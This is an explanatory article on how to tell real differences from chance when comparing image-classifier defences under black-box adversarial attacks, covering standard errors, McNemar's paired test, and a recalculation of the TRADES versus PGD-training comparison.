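# Telling real differences from chance when comparing defences under black-box adversarial attack

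## What a black-box comparison of two defences measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong. Researchers usually study these with image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too faint for a person to notice. They have proposed many defences, which they rank by attacking each one and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Two defences often differ by only a few percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to the defences themselves, and the rest comes from the particular images, chance events in training or the way the researchers built the attack. A single pair of accuracy figures is not enough to work out how much each of these contributed.

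### Attacks and defences

The attacker may change an image only within a limit called epsilon (ε). In the most common setting, no pixel value may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255. Typical limits are 8 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 16 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The limit is part of the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one.

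Most attacks find the change by using gradients. During training, a network's weights move in whatever direction lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack leaves the weights alone and moves the image in whatever direction raises the loss. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within ε of the original image, takes a step of size α, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the limit (the operation Π below), and repeats:

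$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned PGD into a defence. Their form of adversarial training runs PGD against the network during training and updates the weights on the attacked images. In symbols, it looks for the weights that solve

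$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

so that even the worst permitted change δ raises the loss as little as possible.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target (the defended network) and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker lacks that access. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on a second network that they control, called the source or surrogate, and applies them unchanged to the target. A query attack can work without a source network: the attacker sends inputs to the target, reads the outputs and searches for a change that works. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) divides query attacks into score-based ones, which use the target's output probabilities, and decision-based ones, which use only the top label. Both kinds have a query budget, which can be large.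 Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for an attack to need more than 100,000 queries.

Black-box results are worth reporting partly because the operator of a deployed classifier may well keep its weights private. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) calls white-box security the stronger notion, but it calls black-box security the more tractable goal for deployed systems.

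Black-box results also serve as a check on white-box ones, because extra access should never make an attack weaker. If a transfer or query attack does more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed to find examples that exist, often because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients point the attack in unhelpful directions. But Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a network can withstand a transfer attack and still not be robust, because the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the source and target are. They used a stronger attack to reduce a denoising defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, from 75% under its original style of evaluation.

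### One transfer attack, step by step

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used a transfer attack to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

1. They trained a source. One source was an independent copy of the defended target: the same recipe with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as initial weights and data order. Another source was a copy that they trained on ordinary images only, with no defence.
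2. For each test image they ran PGD on the source, with ε = 8 and seven steps.
3. They added each perturbation to its image and passed the result to the target, with no further adjustment.
4. They counted the target's correct answers and divided by the number of images.

The target's clean accuracy was 87.3%. It fell to 86.0% against perturbations from the undefended source and to 64.2% against perturbations from the independent copy. The same seven-step attack, run white-box, reduced it to 50.0%. The target was the same network throughout, so the 22-point difference between the two black-box results is due to the source.

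For a target T, a source S and n test images, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{acc}(T \mid S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_T(x_i+\delta_S(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where $f_T$ gives the target's label, $\delta_S(x_i)$ is the perturbation computed on the source, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Papers differ in which images they count. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong, and its formula doesn't require the target to get the clean image right. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) generally uses 500 images that every source and target gets right before the attack. Without this filter, a defence with lower clean accuracy starts with more errors, which can be mistaken for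 a lack of robustness.

### Three ways to pair sources with targets

To compare defences A and B, a researcher needs at least two such figures and must decide which source to use against which target. Arrows in the table point from source to target.

| Design | Pairings | What differs between the figures for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Common-source comparison | S → A, S → B | The target |
| Swapped comparison | B → A, A → B | The target and the source |
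| Crossed comparison | Every source → every target | The target within each source; the source within each target |

Tramèr and colleagues ran a crossed comparison of five ImageNet networks, and their grid contains examples of the other two designs. Two of the networks, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, were adversarially trained with a single-step attack. Under attack from an undefended Inception v4, the defended Inception ResNet keeps 69.0% accuracy and the defended Inception v3 keeps 63.7%, a gap of 5.3 points. Attacks from the other two undefended networks give gaps of 5.3 and 4.6 points.

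When the two defended networks attack each other, the Inception ResNet keeps 74.3% accuracy and the Inception v3 keeps 64.1%, so the gap grows to 10.2 points. The Inception v3 does about as well as before. The gap grows because perturbations from the defended Inception v3 lower the Inception ResNet's accuracy by about five points less than perturbations from the undefended sources do. Someone who saw only these two accuracies could easily attribute the whole gap to a better defence.

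About two of the five points in the smaller gap may have existed before any attack, because the Inception ResNet was already ahead on clean images, by 80.2% to 78.0%. The gap is also no evidence for one defence over another, since the two networks share a training recipe and differ in architecture.

Using the same source model to attack both defences removes one difference between the tests, but the result still holds only for that source and that attack algorithm. Wang and colleagues built many attacks on a single ResNet-50 and tried them on five defences. Under FGSM, the attack success rate was 8.8% against the denoiser that Uesato and colleagues had broken and 40.0% against an adversarially trained network. Under GRA, a stronger gradient attack, the order reversed with the same source and images, to 73.6% against the denoiser and 49.7% against the adversarially trained network.

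A crossed comparison gives the fullest picture, but someone still has to reduce the grid of results to a ranking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that drew 107 defences and 156 attacks and scored them on 5,000 images. The team behind the same denoiser won with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its entry's accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most damaging attack. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th by average accuracy.

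### What can produce a gap

Suppose that the researcher has fixed ε and the attack algorithm and finds A ahead of B. At least six things could have contributed:

- The defence itself. Training by recipe A may really leave fewer adversarial examples within ε of the test images.
- The test images. They are a finite sample, and another sample would give another gap. Only the discordant images matter here, those that one defence classifies correctly under attack and the other does not.
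- The attack's random start. A second run of PGD begins elsewhere and may succeed on different images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that a 40-step white-box attack left 93.2% accuracy with one start per image and 90.4% with twenty. That is the gain from extra tries; the scatter between one single-start run and the next is a separate quantity.
- The target's seed. Retraining a defence by the same recipe gives a different network, with a somewhat different robust accuracy.
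- The source's seed. The source is a trained network too, and an independent copy of it would yield different perturbations.
- The choice of source, meaning its architecture and the way it was trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks from two groups of sources. The targets kept 48.09% accuracy on average when the sources had ordinary training and 13.16% when the sources were adversarially trained as well. A source can also suit one target better than another, and then even a common-source comparison is lopsided.

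In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared how much different random factors affect ordinary accuracy, with no attacker involved. On five learning tasks, they varied one factor at a time over 200 seeds, holding the others fixed. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training data. The separate variances cannot simply be added, because the factors interact. The study did not test whether the same ranking holds for robust accuracy, and its benchmarks had no counterpart to the source network.

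### Claims about networks and claims about methods

"A is more robust than B" can mean that one trained network, with its particular weights, is more robust than another, or that one training method tends to produce more robust networks than another. Bouthillier and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for ordinary error. The expected error of a single trained predictor is an average over possible inputs. For a whole learning pipeline, the average also covers everything random in training, including the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

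When a claim is about particular trained networks, the target's training seed doesn't matter. A company choosing between two finished classifiers needn't care whether one is ahead because of a lucky seed, since it will deploy that same network. The test images and the attack's random start still matter. The source model matters if the claim covers sources that haven't been tried. "A beats B under attacks from this ResNet-50" is about one source that the researcher has already tried, but "A beats B under transfer attacks" includes untried ones, so both the choice of source and the source's training seed matter.

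A claim about a method has to hold under all of that and also when the target network is retrained with a new seed. Researchers proposing a defence usually want to make this kind of claim, because other people will train their own networks by the recipe. If the researcher trained each defence once, the comparison rests on one network from each recipe. Testing those two networks on ten times as many images would measure the difference between them more precisely, but it would not show how far a second pair, trained with new seeds, would differ from the first.

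## How much of a gap the test images alone can produce

If we attack two trained networks, A and B, from the same fixed source and retrain neither, most of the remaining chance variation comes from the choice of test images (CIFAR-10 has 10,000).

Someone who cares only about those particular 10,000 photographs can ignore the gap that the choice of test images can produce. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars, and two systems can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. People who call one defence more robust than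 another are nearly always talking about generalized accuracy.

### The error on one accuracy

Score each image 1 if the network classifies it correctly under attack and 0 if it doesn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as random draws from a large unseen population, and the same idea works for images. Suppose the network would get a share p of that population right. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

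$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p. If A and B faced separate sets of images, their variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Both errors are largest at 50% accuracy, where they give these 95% margins:

| Test images | One accuracy | Unpaired gap |
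|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images, which adds a lot of computing time under query attack. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) report in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that running the query attacks Square and RayS on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 20 to 30 hours of GPU time. Using only 1,000 images cuts that time by nine tenths but roughly triples the margin of error.

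The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a network gets none of 1,000 images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the network's true accuracy could be above zero. The Wilson interval, which *Spatial-IQ* (2026) uses for accuracies on a test of spatial reasoning, gives a range of 0 to 0.4%.

The images also have to be independent of one another. Ten attacks on each of 1,000 images produce 10,000 results, but these are not equivalent to results from 10,000 independent images, because an image that survives one attack is more likely to survive the next. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within each group of results. On one reading test, it was three times the standard error calculated as if all the results were independent.

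### Why the same images call for a paired test

In practice, researchers test both defences on the same images. Some images are hard for almost any network, so an unlucky sample lowers both accuracies, and its effect partly cancels out of the gap. The unpaired formula ignores this cancellation. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) showed that the unpaired test sometimes found too many false differences in simulations where each algorithm was weak on the half of the data where the other was strong. With real learning algorithms, the test tended to miss true differences.

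The remedy is older. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for judging a difference between two percentages from the same sample. To apply the method here, sort the images into four groups:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | a | b |
| **A wrong** | c | d |

The gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Images in groups a and d add nothing to it, which leaves the discordant images, b and c. Now suppose that A and B would be equally accurate on the whole population. Each discordant image is then as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin. It adds +1 or −1 to b − c, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so b + c such images give a total variance of b + c. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives McNemar's statistic:

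$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the two networks are equally accurate, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of test images, so a test on 10,000 images with 900 discordant ones provides as much evidence as 900 coin tosses.

Dietterich uses the squared form with a small correction for whole-number counts, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), and rejects equality when it exceeds 3.84. For a confidence interval around the gap, the standard error comes from the per-image differences directly:

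$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With few discordant images, the normal approximation behind z becomes unreliable. Berenson and Koppel describe an exact alternative, which uses the binomial distribution to find the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. If 20 discordant images split 15 to 5, the exact p-value is 0.041. The plain z of 2.24 gives 0.025, which overstates the evidence, and the corrected version gives 0.044. On 500 images, a one-point gap can never reach the 5% level in the exact test, because p is 0.0625 even in the strongest case, where only five images are discordant and all five favour A.

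The paired bootstrap gives much the same answer by simulation. The researcher draws n images at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps A's and B's results on each image together. They compute the gap, repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Resampling A's and B's results separately would break the pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two methods on two training runs of a coding model, tested on the same 500 problems. With separate resampling, the difference between the runs could not be distinguished from noise, while paired resampling gave a z of 1.7.

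Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items. It is more useful for a statistic with no simple formula, such as a defence's lowest accuracy across a dozen attacks.

### An invented example

Suppose defence A keeps 61.0% accuracy under a transfer attack and defence B keeps 60.0%, both on the same 10,000 images. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.69 points, so z is 1.45 and the gap looks like noise.

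The paired result depends on a number that robustness papers seldom print. A got 100 more images right than B, so b − c is 100, but b + c could be almost anything:

| Discordant images | Only A correct | Only B correct | z | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 500 | 400 | 3.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| 3,600 | 1,850 | 1,750 | 1.7 | −0.2 to 2.2 points |
| 4,780 | 2,440 | 2,340 | 1.45 | −0.4 to 2.4 points |

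If two networks were equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up about once in a thousand comparisons with 900 discordant images, and about once in ten with 3,600. The one-point gap is significant at the 5% level with fewer than about 2,600 discordant images. The last row shows the unpaired test's assumption that the errors of A and B are unrelated. In that case about 4,780 images would be discordant, and the paired and unpaired tests would agree.

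The two accuracies don't determine the discordant count. It could be as low as 100, if A is right on every image that B is, or as high as 7,900, if no image fools both networks. The z would be 10 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

Wang's rule of thumb, based on measurements of language models, is that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. In the invented example, the rule would give about 2,400 discordant images and a z of 2.0, close to the threshold for significance. But image classifiers under attack may not follow the rule.

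*Auto-ART* (2026) lists two neighbouring entries from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, with robust accuracies of 66.10% and 65.87%. On 10,000 images, the difference is 23 images, and the unpaired z is 0.34, which is far from significant. The difference would be significant in the paired test only if the two networks differed on fewer than 138 images, or 1.4% of the test set.

Papers that compare defences should therefore publish per-image results. A file with one row per image and one column of zeros and ones for each pairing of source and target is enough to run McNemar's test. Adding a column for each target's clean results would let readers exclude images that a network misclassified before the attack. Reporting a standard error beside each accuracy is not a substitute because, as Wang points out, anyone can compute it from the accuracy.

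Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release results for each question, and some language model benchmarks already do. *Spatial-IQ* reports exact paired McNemar tests between models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for language model tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

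### Randomness in the attack

Wu and colleagues ran each attack three times on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks to measure how much accuracy varies between runs. They reported spreads of 0.02 to 0.04 for PGD, 0.01 to 0.09 for Square and at most 0.02 for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. They label these figures variances but discuss them as if they were percentage points. If they are variances, the spreads in points are their square roots, about 0.14 to 0.20 for PGD and up to 0.3 for Square. Either way, the spreads are smaller than the standard error of roughly half a point that comes from using 10,000 test images. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, but the difference in size is clear.

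The spread is small because most images survive every run or fail every run. A spread of 0.03 points is three images in 10,000, which is what we would expect if only 36 images had an even chance of surviving each run.

To see how this randomness relates to the choice of images, let x be the chance that a particular image survives one run of the attack. It varies from image to image, with an average of p. The variance of a single score then splits into two parts:

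$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first part, which Wang calls data noise, comes from the choice of images, and the second, prediction noise, comes from the attack's random start. Their sum is still p(1 − p), so an error bar from a single run already includes the variation from the random start, as long as the attack draws a separate start for each image.

Repeated runs on the same images measure only the variation between runs, so their spread can be tiny even when a new set of images would reverse the ranking. *Auto-ART* computes its uncertainties over five seeds, which for PGD change only the attack's starting point. Error bars of this kind show only how repeatable a result is on those images. Wang criticises a language model benchmark for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Model-Behavior Alignment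 under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, and a robustness paper should do the same.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. This helps a lot with language models, where Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise. It would do little for an adversarially trained classifier, judging by the spreads Wu and colleagues found.

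Restarts differ from repeated runs because, with ten restarts, the researcher counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all ten attempts. Adding restarts therefore cannot raise accuracy. This measures a stricter kind of robustness, and the comparison is fair only if both defences face the same number of attempts. In a transfer attack, the researcher must also say whether the winning attempt is chosen using the source or the target. An attacker can choose the start that does the most damage to the source without querying the target. Counting a success whenever any of ten perturbations fools the target takes ten queries per image.

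### Defences that are random at test time

Some defences add fresh random noise to every input, so the same attacked image can get the right label on one try and the wrong label on the next. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who resubmits the same image. If the defence labels it correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$.

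In an extreme hypothetical case, two defences each have 60% robust accuracy, but one always gets the same 60% of images right, while the other has a 60% chance of getting any image right on each try. If a defence must get an image right on all ten of ten tries, the first still has 60% accuracy and the second has about 0.6%. McNemar's test on a single try per image would show no significant difference between them.

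Random noise can also raise the measured accuracy by disrupting the attack. Wu and colleagues added noise to already attacked images and tested them on the strongest of their eight networks. Its accuracy rose from 71.76% to 77.58% against Square, but only from 69.16% to 69.34% against PGD. They explain that Square stops at its first success, which tends to lie just past the decision boundary, where a little noise often restores the right label. Much of the six-point gain would then come from this stopping rule, and an attacker who kept searching might eliminate that gain. Noise also made the results vary more between runs, with spreads of up to 0.29 on the eight networks.

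Lucas and colleagues tried removing the randomness from defences. One of these, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model before classifying it. Under an adaptive version of PGD, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. They conclude that the cleaning step supplies most of the robustness. The other 21 points may only reflect this attack's weakness against changing noise, and testing more images would not show whether they do.

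For a random defence, a researcher can average several tries on each image to get that image's score. McNemar's test only works with scores of zero or one, but Miller's paired standard error also works with fractions. It is the standard deviation of the per-image differences between A's and B's scores, divided by √n, where n is the number of images, however many tries each one gets.

### Retrained networks and other sources

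A z of 3.3 is good evidence that A, with its present weights, is more accurate than B on images of this kind under this attack from this source. It is not evidence about the methods used to produce A and B, or about attacks from other sources. Dietterich says that McNemar's test does not measure variation from the training data or from randomness inside the learning algorithm, and recommends it for comparing algorithms only when both kinds of variation are small.

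Random starts vary independently from image to image, so their effect averages out over a large test set, but a new training seed can shift the results on many images together. Given enough images, even two models trained independently with the same recipe will usually differ significantly, because their true accuracies are unlikely to be exactly equal. Wang ran paired tests on language models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than expected between equally accurate models on the question-answering benchmark NQ, and less common on another benchmark, HellaSwag.

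## What swapping source and target shows: the TRADES comparison recalculated

Even when the gap in a swapped comparison is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, B may score higher than A only because attacks made with B's gradients are stronger than those made with A's.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a defence called TRADES and compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, both with a common source and with source and target swapped. Later defences have outperformed both methods, but the paper contains enough figures to calculate how much of each gap could have come from the source networks or from accuracy on clean images.

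### Separating the source from the target

Let a(S,T) be the accuracy that target T keeps under a transfer attack built on source S. A simple model splits it into four parts:

$$a(S,T) = m + r(T) - s(S) + i(S,T)$$

Here m is the average accuracy over every pairing in the study. The target term r(T) is how many points T scores above the average target, and the source term s(S) is how many points more S lowers accuracy than the average source does. The interaction i(S,T) is whatever remains. It is negative when S does unusually well against T and positive when S does unusually badly. To give the terms definite values, r and s must each sum to zero over the networks in the study, and the interactions must sum to zero for every source and every target.

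In a swapped comparison, B's accuracy is m + r(B) − s(A) + i(A,B), and A's is m + r(A) − s(B) + i(B,A). Subtracting one from the other gives

$$a(A,B) - a(B,A) = [r(B)-r(A)] + [s(B)-s(A)] + [i(A,B)-i(B,A)]$$

When two models are compared by swapping source and target, the one that produces stronger attacks looks more robust than it is. Suppose that A and B are equally robust, that there is no interaction between source and target, and that B's attacks lower accuracy by 4 points more than A's. If B keeps 67% accuracy under attack from A, then A keeps only 63% under attack from B. B looks 4 points more robust only because it faced the weaker attack.

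With a common source, the difference is

$$a(S,B) - a(S,A) = [r(B)-r(A)] + [i(S,B)-i(S,A)]$$

Using the same source for every target cancels the source's strength but not the interaction between source and target, which can be large. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used a single TRADES network as the source for attacks on seven CIFAR-10 networks. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random start, an undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy and a PGD-trained network kept 70.2%. In a white-box test with the same attack, the undefended network fell to 0.0% and the PGD-trained one to 48.3%. The common source was fair in that both targets received the same perturbations, but those perturbations were much better suited to attacking the defended target.

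The same thing happens with other attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that switching from an undefended source to a defended one raised attack success against defended targets by 6.42 points on average. Against an undefended ResNet-50, undefended sources did better by 35.19 points. A source's strength therefore depends on the target, and s(S) is only an average over the targets in the study.

### When a swap would be fair

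There is a simple theory in which the swap has no source problem at all. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximate the loss near an image by a straight slope. If the attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta\ell_{S \to T} \approx \epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\,\cos(g_S, g_T)$$

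where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the gradients of the two networks' losses with respect to the image. The size of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is. The cosine measures how closely the two gradients line up, and it is the same whichever network is the source. Swapping the networks would therefore compare only the sizes of their gradients, and neither could have an advantage as a source.

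Real attacks break this symmetry. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attack uses only the sign of the source's gradient, so the two directions no longer give matching results. PGD also takes many steps over a curved loss surface. Demontis and colleagues found that sources tend to transfer better when their loss surface changes little from one training set to another, which is a property of the source alone. Their formula also multiplies its terms, whereas the model above adds them, so we should expect some interaction even between well-behaved networks.

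### A swap won by the stronger source

An early set of crossed comparisons shows how far the symmetry fails in practice. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods. They trained each kind twice, from different initial weights, and attacked each set with adversarial examples made on the other, using an iterative attack at ε = 16.

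One of their methods was adversarial training with single-step examples. Another was ensemble adversarial training, which also uses single-step examples built on other, already trained networks. These are the accuracies for that pair, in per cent:

| Source | Single-step target | Ensemble target |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step copy | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Ensemble copy | 49.3 | 39.5 |

A swapped comparison would use only the 59.1 and the 49.3, which put the ensemble network ahead by 9.8 points. But the single-step network is ahead under both sources, by 13.6 points in one row and 9.8 in the other. The ensemble network comes out ahead in the swapped comparison because its copy is a far stronger source. Replacing the single-step source with the ensemble source lowers accuracy by 23.4 points for one target and 19.6 for the other.

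The error can also penalise a defence whose networks are weak sources of attacks. Na and colleagues added a "pivot loss" to single-step training to pull the network's internal representation of an attacked image towards that of the clean one. In one of their grids, the 20-layer network with the pivot loss beat the one without it under all three common sources. In a swap it would have lost, scoring 27.7% against 30.4%, because networks trained with the pivot loss made weaker attacks.

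### What independent copies add

Swapping source and target leaves out two cells of the table above, the ones in which each network is attacked from a copy of itself. The source has to be a copy because attacking A from A itself would be a white-box attack.

Write A′ and B′ for the independent copies that serve as sources, R for r(B) − r(A) and S for s(B′) − s(A′). In a two-by-two table, the rule that interactions sum to zero forces them to be equal on each diagonal, so they cancel from both of these differences:

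$$a(A',B) - a(B',A) = R + S$$

$$a(B',B) - a(A',A) = R - S$$

The swap gives the difference in robustness (R) plus the difference in source strength (S). The own-copy cells give R − S. The average of the two results is R, and half the difference between them is S.

For the ensemble network against the single-step one, the swap gives 9.8 and the own-copy cells give 39.5 − 72.7 = −33.2, so R is −11.7 and S is 21.5. Averaged over these two sources, the ensemble network is 11.7 points less robust than the single-step one, and its copy is 21.5 points stronger as a source. The ranking can differ for other sources. Under attack from an undefended network, the same ensemble network was ahead, by 82.7% to 80.5%.

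Four accuracies determine four quantities exactly, leaving no data to estimate the error. As a check, Na and colleagues' other grid, which swaps the sources and targets, gives an R of +17.1 and an S of 34.5. A swapped comparison there would have shown a gap of 51.6 points, two thirds of it due to source strength. The ensemble network is the stronger source in both grids, but the sign of the robustness difference changes. A single two-by-two table can separate the effects of source and target for the networks in it and still be a poor guide to the training methods.

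Interaction can also be so large that R means little. Na and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an undefended and an adversarially trained 20-layer network:

| Source | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended copy | 2.7 | 55.8 |
| Adversarially trained copy | 60.1 | 28.5 |

Each network is most vulnerable to attacks made on a network trained the same way. The swap compares 60.1% with 55.8% and puts the undefended network ahead by 4.3 points. In the grid with the sources and targets exchanged, the swap puts the defended network ahead by 6.4 points. The interaction between source and target moves every cell by about 21 points, several times more than either swapped gap. Na and colleagues recommend testing a defence against sources trained in the same way, but a swap omits that cell.

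### The TRADES black-box tables

TRADES trains a network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

The first loss is small when the network labels clean images correctly, and the second is small when changing the image within the limit barely changes the network's output. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them, and a higher weight usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 6. Their black-box tests used the network with a weight of 1.

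They compared it with a PGD-trained network, which they label "Madry". The common source was a network with ordinary training. The attack was PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Each data set has 10,000 test images, and the last column gives the unpaired z for the gap:

| Data set | Attack built on | PGD-trained | TRADES | Gap (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No attack | 99.36% | 99.48% | 0.12 | 1.1 |
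| MNIST | Undefended network | 97.43% | 97.63% | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | Each other | 97.38% | 97.66% | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 85.49% | 88.64% | 3.15 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended network | 84.39% | 87.60% | 3.21 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Each other | 66.00% | 70.14% | 4.14 | 6.3 |

The common-source gap on MNIST is 20 images. Under McNemar's paired test, that is significant at the 5% level only if at most 104 images were discordant, meaning that they fooled one network but not the other. The attack fooled the PGD-trained network on 257 images and the TRADES network on 237, so at least 195 images would have to have fooled both. That is possible, since both networks received the same perturbations, but the published figures don't include the overlap. The swapped gap of 28 images would be significant with up to 204 discordant images. In the swap, each network receives a different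 altered version of an image, so their failures may overlap less.

On CIFAR-10, the conclusion is the same whatever the number of discordant images. Even if no image fooled both networks, the common-source comparison would have 2,801 discordant images and z would still be 6.1. In the swap, the lowest possible z is 5.2. The choice of test images alone is therefore very unlikely to explain either gap.

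Neither black-box table shows how much results vary across random seeds, so the z of 6.5 supports a claim about these two networks but not about TRADES as a method.

### How much of the gap existed before the attack

The TRADES network was 3.15 points ahead on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.21 points ahead under attack from the undefended source, so almost all of its lead under attack was already present on clean images.

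Zhang and colleagues' own theory offers a natural way to make the adjustment. They split robust error, the share of images that some permitted change can make the network get wrong, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of clean images the network misclassifies. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. A transfer attack finds only some of the images near a boundary, so the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack is a rough lower estimate of boundary error.

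The attack from the undefended source lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.10 points and the TRADES network's by 1.04, a difference of six images. The attack was so weak that the test mostly measured clean accuracy again.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison with single-step FGSM, where the adjustment reverses the order. The TRADES network was more accurate under attack, at 86.84% to the PGD-trained network's 84.02%, but this 2.82-point lead was smaller than its lead on clean images. The attack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy by 1.80 points and the PGD-trained network's by 1.47.

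The choice of TRADES network also matters. The network with a weight of 6 has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and is much more robust under white-box PGD than the one with a weight of 1, with 56.61% accuracy compared with 49.14%. If attacks from the undefended source had also lowered its accuracy by about a point, it would have scored roughly 84%, slightly below the PGD-trained network's 84.39%. It would therefore probably have lost the common-source comparison, which the network with a weight of 1 won.

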